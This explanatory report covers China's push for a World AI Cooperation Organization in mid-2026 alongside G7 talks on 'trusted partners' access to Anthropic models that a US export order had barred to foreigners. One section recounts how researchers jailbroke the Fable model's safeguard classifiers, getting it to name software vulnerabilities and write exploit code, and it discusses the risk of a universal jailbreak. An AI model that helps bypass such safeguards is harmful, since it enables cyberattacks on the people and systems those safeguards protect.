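# Wang Yi's call for a world AI cooperation organization during the June 2026 G7 summit

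## The event and what a reader needs to know to follow it

On 17 June 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a news conference in Beijing that China was speeding up preparations for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body of governments. He said everyone was welcome to join (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). The same day, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of wealthy democracies, were finishing a three-day summit in the French lakeside town of Évian-les-Bains. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates there had been discussing whether a limited number of "trusted partners" could use the most advanced American AI models (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Five days earlier the US government had barred foreign nationals from two of those models, both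 made by the American company Anthropic.

Neither event was formally a reply to the other. Wang's news conference launched a government white paper on global governance and began at 10 a.m. in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). It was then 4 a.m. in Évian, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had not yet met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) dates that meeting to the same Wednesday. Reuters, however, had reported the trusted-partners story the day before. Journalists compared the two events anyway. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasted Chinese models that anyone can download, cheaply or for free, with American ones that require a subscription and increasingly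 fall under export controls.

### The G7

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them first met in 1975, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The European Union attends every summit but does not count as one of the seven (Reuters explainer in Malay Mail, 2026).

The G7 has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One country holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit, provides the staff and money, and decides which outsiders to invite. France took over on 1 January 2026. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea came to the Évian summit as guests; China received no invitation, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a background paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. However,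 G7 members and guests held a videoconference with China on 11 June about imbalances in the world economy. Macron (2026) described it as the first such contact in over twenty years in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. A country can also work with both the G7 and WAICO. Brazil's president attended the Évian summit in June, and Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in July.

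G7 declarations are not binding international law, and every pledge depends on leaders keeping their promises at home, as Janas (2026) explains in *The G7 Foreign Ministers' Summit is happening in France*. In the one paragraph on frontier AI in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders only "ask" their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss risks and opportunities and a group of cyber experts to share information, and "encourage" dialogue between agencies. The paragraph contains nothing on trusted partners. Even if all seven leaders had endorsed that idea in writing, foreigners would have regained access only once the US government changed its own order.

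### Wang Yi

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi* lists Wang, born in 1953, as foreign minister, director of the office of the Communist Party's Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, and a member of the Political Bureau, or Politburo, of the party's Central Committee. The party posts matter more than the ministry because the party directs the government in China, and the Politburo, with about two dozen members, stands near the top of the party. Wang helps make the policy that foreign ministers in many countries only carry out, so his words on 17 June were a statement of what China intended to do. He signed the treaty for China a month later.

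### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, sets no fixed threshold for the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, and treats the boundary as shifting with the technology. A model at the frontier in June may be unremarkable by the following spring, so an order that names two models, as the American one did, covers less and less of the frontier unless officials keep adding models to the order.

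"Closed" and "open-weight" describe who holds a copy of a model's weights. Training produces mainly these weights, a very large set of numbers that the model uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of access to them. The first four count as closed because the weights stay with the company. Outsiders may have no access at all, use the model through an app, send it requests from their own software, or adapt it to their own tasks through the company's service. The other three levels are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. They differ in whether the training data and code are included and in what the licence allows.

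"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though speakers often use them interchangeably. Most developers who publish their weights withhold the training code and data, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Speaking beside Wang, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, referred to an "open-source" Chinese ecosystem. Both Chinese and American companies release open-weight models. The safety report lists R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous, as open-weight, along with Llama 4 from the American company Meta. OpenAI, also American, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

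The difference matters when a government wants to cut off access. Users of a closed model have no copy of it. They send requests to computers the owner controls, so anyone who can give the owner orders can cut off access for everyone or for people of a certain nationality. This can happen within hours. Anthropic received the American directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the same evening that it was disabling both models. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying.

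A developer cannot switch off downloaded weights, because the copy runs on the user's own machine without the developer's knowledge or consent. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users from finding it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still get it from anyone who stored or reposted a copy. A government can forbid the next release and try to keep the chips that large models need from reaching a country, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

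That permanence also makes flaws harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can repair it for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily. Only people who run the weights themselves, or have somebody they trust run them, are protected against a cut-off. A person who uses DeepSeek through its own app depends on the company's servers just as a customer of Anthropic does.

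Frontier models tend to be closed, but the definitions don't require it. According to the February 2026 safety report, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

### Export controls, the Global South and capacity building

An export control is a government rule on which goods, software or services may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive of 12 June applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The US had used such controls on computer chips for years, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes limits on access to the models themselves as a newer and sharper instrument.

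China uses the term "Global South" throughout its statements about WAICO. The term means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It is a political label more than a geographic one, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. China considers itself part of the group. No treaty or register defines the membership, so a claim to speak for the Global South is hard to verify.

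"Capacity building" is help with the skills, computing, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. China says the organization will focus on capacity building and practical partnerships, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The term can cover anything from a two-week seminar for civil servants to a national data centre. The existing Chinese work that Zhou described on 17 June is closer to the seminar. He spoke of exchanges and training programmes that help developing countries close gaps in technology, talent and governance, as Zhao reported.

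### How a treaty creates an organization

WAICO is an intergovernmental organization, which states create by treaty and join as members. Creating one takes five steps. News reports tend not to distinguish them, so the same organization can appear to have been founded several times.

Governments create an international body by first negotiating a text, usually after one of them proposes the body and circulates a draft. China made its proposal on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, and offered Shanghai as the seat. Once negotiators settle the wording, a government that dislikes a clause can generally only stay out, or record a reservation if the treaty permits one.

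Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that signing made them founding members. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with others such as Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba. By November China counted 38 founding members. Signing a treaty of this kind records a state's intention to join but does not normally bind it to the whole text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies treaty law, a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A founding member may still have no other obligations under the agreement.

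Ratification binds a state to the agreement. Each state obtains the approval its constitution requires, from a parliament or a cabinet, and then formally notifies the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. In China the approval came from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify. Some states use a different word for the equivalent step. Russia's government "accepted" the agreement in a decision that it published on 18 November, and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

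A treaty enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, usually a minimum number of ratifications, sometimes followed by a waiting period. Until then, unless the signatories agree to apply the treaty provisionally, the organization does not legally exist, even if leaders have announced it. CGTN's *World AI Conference* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the establishment of WAICO on 17 July. His announcement came one day after the signing and nearly four months before the first ratification.

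The last step is a first meeting, at which the members adopt rules and a budget and choose a head. This meeting can come long after signature, even when nobody objects. Governments signed the World Health Organization's constitution in July 1946, but it did not enter into force until April 1948, when enough of them had ratified it. The first assembly met that June.

### Dates

- 26 July 2025: China proposes a global AI cooperation organization.
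- 1 January 2026: France takes over the presidency of the G7.
- 11 June 2026: The G7 and its guest countries hold a videoconference with China on economic imbalances.
- 12 June 2026: The US government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 15 June 2026: The G7 summit opens in Évian-les-Bains.
- 17 June 2026: Wang Yi says in Beijing that China is speeding up the creation of WAICO; the G7 summit ends.
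- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- 17 July 2026: Xi Jinping announces the establishment of WAICO.
- 9 November 2026: Brasil de Fato reports that China is the first country to ratify the agreement.
- 18 November 2026: Russia publishes its acceptance of the agreement.

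## How China came to propose the organization, 2023 to spring 2026

### The initiative of October 2023

On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most of WAICO's aims do appear in the 2023 text, but China was then talking about an institution inside the UN.

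Many of the principles in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, could have come from almost any government: AI should stay under human control, the law should protect personal data, and testing should match the level of risk. The passages on access are more distinctive. China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Though China did not name the United States, these objections were plainly aimed at Washington, which had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year.

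The initiative's last sentence matters most for WAICO. It supported discussions within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI", whereas WAICO's name refers to "cooperation". The ministry had listed this support among the initiative's core points on the day of Xi's speech, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative to Guterres with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China did not name the institution, suggest where to base it or describe its powers.

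### The UN resolution of 2024 and the plan that followed

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that China had proposed, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The American Society of International Law noted that it followed an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly had adopted that March. Neither country blocked the other's resolution.

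The Assembly encouraged richer countries to offer training courses, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". It left out military AI. The Assembly was more cautious about open models than China had been the year before, and mentioned their potential risks as well as their benefits. Resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, and this one committed no money. The Assembly urged other international bodies to make full use of existing mechanisms, and did not ask for a new organization. It also supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation.

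In September 2024 China and Zambia hosted a meeting at UN headquarters to follow up the resolution. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024). Wang (2024) said there, in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, that the resolution had 143 co-sponsors, and he announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan had ten actions under five headings: infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. Wang mostly said China was ready to work with others. The only target with both a number and a deadline was ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China and the UN Secretariat had already held a first workshop in Shanghai, with participants from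 nearly 40 countries. Wang also proposed a "group of friends", an informal UN grouping of states that promote a cause together.

Wang went further on institutions than the 2023 text did. He argued that an AI governance mechanism including every country "should be established within the U.N. framework". Ten months later, China proposed a separate body, likely to be based in a Chinese city. None of the Chinese documents explains the change. One possible reason is that a UN institution would have needed the agreement of countries that did not want one, while a separate treaty needs only the states willing to sign it.

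### The proposal of 26 July 2025

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organization at the opening of WAIC in Shanghai. Fudan University counted more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the conference, and ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries. Li called for the early formation of a global framework and rules with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* presented the proposal as China offering itself as an alternative to the United States, which Li did not name.

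That afternoon, a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, gave the fullest early account of the new body. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) gave WAICO three tasks. They match the three general suggestions that WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* lists from Li's speech: wider access, cooperation on innovation, and joint governance.

The first task Ma described for WAICO was commercial. It was to be a "platform connecting supply with demand" and help break down barriers to the movement of production factors between countries (such as labour, capital and, in Chinese officials' usage, data). China has AI models and equipment to sell and most developing countries do not, so such a platform would be useful to Chinese companies as well as to their customers. The second task was to carry on with the 2024 resolution and the capacity-building plan, which China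 was already doing without an organization.

WAICO's third and most ambitious task was to help countries coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and "gradually" arrive at a global framework. Ma promised full respect for differences between national policies, but did not explain how states with different policies would come to share standards, or whether a state could ignore a standard it disliked.

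Ma told the meeting that China was "currently considering" Shanghai for the headquarters. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) called the choice tentative. The English name was also unsettled. Ma used "World AI Cooperation Organization", while Xinhua wrote of a "global" organization, without capitals.

China now had to explain how a new body would fit beside the UN. Earlier that month the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, had adopted a declaration on AI governance. According to Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, they rejected fragmentation and duplication among AI governance bodies and wanted the UN to remain central. Ma praised the BRICS statement in the same speech that promoted WAICO, and said the UN would be the "main channel" of AI governance and WAICO would "complement"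 its work. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the UN "the core role". These phrases don't specify which body would do what. By Ma's description, WAICO would do capacity building and work on common rules, and the UN was already doing some of both.

### Two action plans in one week

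China also published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at the conference, which has thirteen points and does not mention WAICO. Three days earlier, on 23 July, the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan. The plans came out too close together for either to have been written as a reply. Trump had ordered the American plan early in the new term, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, and three days is not enough time for a government to settle on a new international organization and a candidate city for it. Other governments still read the two plans together, and the plans had a good deal in common on open models.

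The American plan, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes a case for open models that a Chinese official could have made. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and governments can run them without sending sensitive data to a vendor. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they might become world standards, and it wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release their models. In its own plan, China called for cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for those communities, and shared technical documentation. It limited the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

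China started ahead in this contest. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) said that Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek already underpinned academic research and industrial use in many countries. The British think tank argued that such models are an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider for governments worried about their sovereignty.

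The plans differ more on exports. The Trump administration offered the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would collect proposals for export packages from groups of companies, and deals would have to meet American security requirements. An executive order issued the same day set up an American AI Exports Program for this purpose, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The administration said that countries that could not buy American technology would turn to America's rivals.

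The same chapter of the American plan also called for tighter export controls. The administration wanted to check where advanced chips were and to control more of the components in chipmaking machines. Allies were to adopt matching controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what the United States withheld. If allies backfilled, Washington could use tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. These measures mostly concerned hardware, and buyers of American AI services had little warning from the plan that Washington might cut them off from a model, as it did in June 2026.

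In its plan, China called for removing technology barriers and for helping the Global South with power supply, networks, data centres and computing. It did not propose an alliance or threaten countries that stayed out. But China, too, was interested in sales. The plan's list of capacity-building measures includes "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", an idea that Ma put first among WAICO's tasks.

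The two governments were furthest apart on international bodies. The Trump administration complained that too many efforts at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere had promoted burdensome regulation or been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American diplomats to counter this, and preferred to agree on controls with smaller groups of countries rather than rely on multilateral treaty bodies alone. China put the UN first, and backed the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the UN was then setting up. For technical standards it pointed to existing organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union, which is somewhat at odds with the standards work that Ma assigned to WAICO on the same day.

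*Reading between the lines*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the American plan's aim of countering China in international bodies but found its tone somewhat antagonistic. It said the plan presents foreign partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. The criticism is fair, but the comparison flatters China a little because the two documents are of different kinds. The American plan lists instructions to named departments and includes material that a government would usually keep out of a diplomatic text. The Chinese document is a diplomatic text whose sentences mostly begin "We need to", and it sets no deadlines for ministries.

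### Tianjin and Gyeongju

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian political and security group led by China and Russia, held its summit in Tianjin five weeks after Li's speech. The leaders adopted a declaration on AI on 1 September 2025. In the translation that Geopolitechs published as *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, they supported the UN's central role and welcomed China's capacity-building plan and its group of friends. They also promised to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", which is almost exactly Ma's third task for WAICO. Neither this declaration nor the AI passage of the summit's main declaration mentions WAICO, even though the summit was the obvious place for China to get an early endorsement from friendly governments, if it wanted one. In the main declaration, the leaders took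 note of ideas for an AI cooperation mechanism within the SCO.

The AI declaration opens with a list of nine SCO members that omits India, which is also a member. China and at least four of the other eight (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia) signed the WAICO agreement the following July.

At the same summit Xi proposed a Global Governance Initiative, as The Next Web recalled in June 2026. It is separate from the similarly named AI initiative of 2023 and covers international institutions in general. Its five principles are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and a focus on real action. The initiative made WAICO part of a larger Chinese argument that existing institutions give developing countries too little say. The white paper that Wang launched in June 2026 makes the same argument.

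China published another AI document, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), on 23 September. It proposes national campaigns to use AI in public services, science, industry, culture and education, with examples such as telemedicine for remote regions. It does not mention WAICO either, so for three months after Li's speech, China's published plans for international cooperation on AI gave the proposed organization no role.

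Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States. These were his first comments on it, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). Fudan University called this the first time that China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit. The premier's proposal, made at a conference in Shanghai, could have faded quietly, but after Xi took it up, its failure would have reflected on him.

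The speech gave the proposal prestige but very little detail. The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2025), describes WAICO in one sentence, giving its purpose as providing the world with "public goods on AI". It mentions neither the organization's seat nor the UN. Reuters reported that Xi also spoke of the body setting governance rules. In Fudan's milder account, WAICO would provide its public goods through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards. The official summary does not make clear whether Xi meant an organization that sets rules or one that helps governments compare theirs.

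The meaning of "public good" is unclear here too. In economics, it is something that people can use without using it up, and that nobody can easily stop them from using. A model that anyone can download comes close to this, but a place on a training course does not. Chinese officials applied the term to AI itself in the July action plan, to WAICO in Ma's speech, and, in Gyeongju, to whatever WAICO would provide.

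### What was settled before June 2026

By the spring of 2026 China had committed to creating the body, and Xi had endorsed it. Its three tasks stayed the same from Ma's speech onward, as did the promises to respect sovereignty and admit any willing country. CGTN's description of WAICO on 17 June 2026 used nearly the same phrases as Xinhua's the previous July, and Shanghai was still only "tentatively planned" as the seat. None of the Chinese statements mentions another city, so the tentative wording was probably a courtesy to the countries China was inviting to discuss the arrangements.

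China had also not indicated who would pay, how members would vote, or whether the organization could adopt rules that bind them. It had not proposed a formal agreement making the organization a UN specialized agency, like the World Health Organization. It was somewhat unclear whom WAICO was for. Ma had welcomed all countries, but Yao, whose team at Fudan reviewed the proposal in July 2026, called it a cooperation platform "for the Global South".

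The preparatory talks are the least documented part of this history. In July 2025 Ma invited all "sincere and willing" countries to take part in the preparatory work, and Xinhua reported that China was ready to discuss arrangements with those that wanted to join. Neither named a country that had accepted. Fudan's June 2026 chronology lists no meetings, drafts or participants between Gyeongju and the announcement that preparations were speeding up. Some negotiation must have taken place, since 29 governments had a finished text to sign by mid-July 2026. These sources do not show when it began or how much of China's draft the other governments changed.

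## The American order of 12 June and the G7 talks on trusted partners

Since 2023 China had objected to countries using their lead in AI to hold others back, and until June 2026 its main complaint was about American restrictions on chips. The order of 12 June covered British, German and Japanese users of two American models as well as Chinese users, and for a few weeks America's allies also complained about American control.

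### Two releases of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use it to find flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic rates Mythos as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

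An earlier Mythos model had worried officials since April, when Anthropic announced what it could do. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, back to that announcement. The order lets developers show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for dangers to cybersecurity and national security. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the arrangement is voluntary and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security reports that Trump had pulled a draft in May, hours before a signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

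Developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get a model early, according to S&P Global (2026). The phrase was therefore in use in Washington two weeks before diplomats used it with a different meaning at Évian.

### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

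The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

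The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter of 12 June. It forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

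Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French citizen working in Boston. So the company switched off both models for everyone but left its others running.

The American order was a letter from a cabinet secretary to one company about two models. It barred foreigners from using them, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) correctly reports that the government did not order a general shutdown. Some accounts shorten this into an American order to shut the models down worldwide. The Next Web, for example, wrote of an order "to switch off its top systems", although the same article explains the real sequence. *G7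 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) says Trump signed an executive order banning foreigners from America's latest and best models, but his executive order of that month was the voluntary one.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security immediately require a single company to seek a licence, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

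Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cites. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied this regulation to the citizens of every country but one.

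It is also doubtful that a foreigner who uses Fable receives an export, since the weights stay with the company. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

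Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that access may give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival company puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. But the department's rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of distillation should carry no more weight than the possibility of recovering source code.

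Rozenshtein is slightly less critical of the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. A model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That theory would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would still have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other available models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. Their questions appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, while Anthropic negotiated instead.

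### The security case

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own admissions that Fable is Mythos behind a set of filters and that it doubts any developer can make such filters impossible to bypass. The company thinks somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. By its own count, it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If a hostile intelligence service found a universal jailbreak first, it would have a tool better than almost any human at breaking into computers, and Washington might learn of it only from the attacks. Losing a model for a few weeks costs money, but that loss is easier to repair than the damage from an attack on a power grid. An official who believes this should act on a credible report of a bypass and study the details afterwards.

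Judging by Anthropic's later tests, the Amazon report looks like a weak basis for acting. Less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but the government has offered little to counter these results. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global reported. He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

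Nationality is also a poor way to sort dangerous users from safe ones. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a spy can open an account in an American's name. The security argument supports taking Fable off the market until Anthropic repaired it and limiting Mythos to vetted users. It is a much weaker argument for treating Americans differently from everyone else, which is the part of the order that the allies at Évian attacked.

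### The dinner on 15 June

The first Reuters report on trusted partners said the G7 leaders themselves had discussed the idea. The longer version in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), gives a narrower account of who took part. One of the three diplomatic sources said that representatives of a number of countries had raised wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of Monday's opening dinner. The Financial Times reported the story first.

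A second source said the partners could be countries or companies. If a whole country were a partner, any hospital or start-up there could presumably use the models, and its government would have to keep them from people who might misuse them. American officials could instead pick companies one by one, in which case a bank in Frankfurt might get a model that the German government could not use.

The diplomats argued that the best models would help G7 countries build stronger protection against cyberattacks by rivals such as China. The argument had some force, because the order had interrupted work of this kind. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. The allies were therefore partly asking to restore access they had had the week before.

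Diplomats also told The National (2026) that setting up trusted partners was the way to stop China from catching up. A White House official made no promises in reply, saying only that the president's team had an open line to allies and remained committed to addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

The allies also objected to their dependence on American AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Making China the elephant in the room'*). Renda feared that Washington was starting to use AI as a weapon against its friends. Paul Midy asked the French parliament what the public would say if the country's nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump (Midy, in *Accès à Fable 5*). The comparison is overblown, since Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors still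 worked. But companies that had built their products on Fable lost it in an evening and could not know which model would be next.

### Macron's efforts

Macron planned to meet Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Meta, according to Bloomberg. He made a commercial argument to Washington that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment. Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks.

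Macron said it was "a good thing" that the Americans recognized the danger of such models, but a bad thing that their reaction was in some ways "strictly nationalist" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026)). Like Washington, he wanted to keep advanced models away from authoritarian governments. They disagreed over whether to limit access to the United States or extend it to a group of democracies. Both approaches would exclude China and, if the number of partners was limited, probably most developing countries. On the same day, Wang Yi invited every country to join WAICO.

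Macron also planned for France to put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to Newsday (2026). In the meantime, he wanted governments' security agencies to start working together directly.

### What the companies proposed

Trump came to Wednesday's working lunch on AI with Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The heads of twelve companies also attended. Japan's foreign ministry lists Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan among the companies, as well as the American giants. The lunch was private, so much of what follows comes from attendees or people who had heard from them.

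Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, jointly asked the leaders to support an American-led effort to set international rules, according to Quartz (2026). PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing CNBC's source, reports that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, exclude China from trade in chips and critical components, and work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Structured access would mean agreed conditions for who may use the models.

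Altman proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing models and impartially assess their abilities and risks. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. According to the Financial Times, as summarized by Financial News (2026), he also argued that all the countries at the lunch should share cyber-defence technology.

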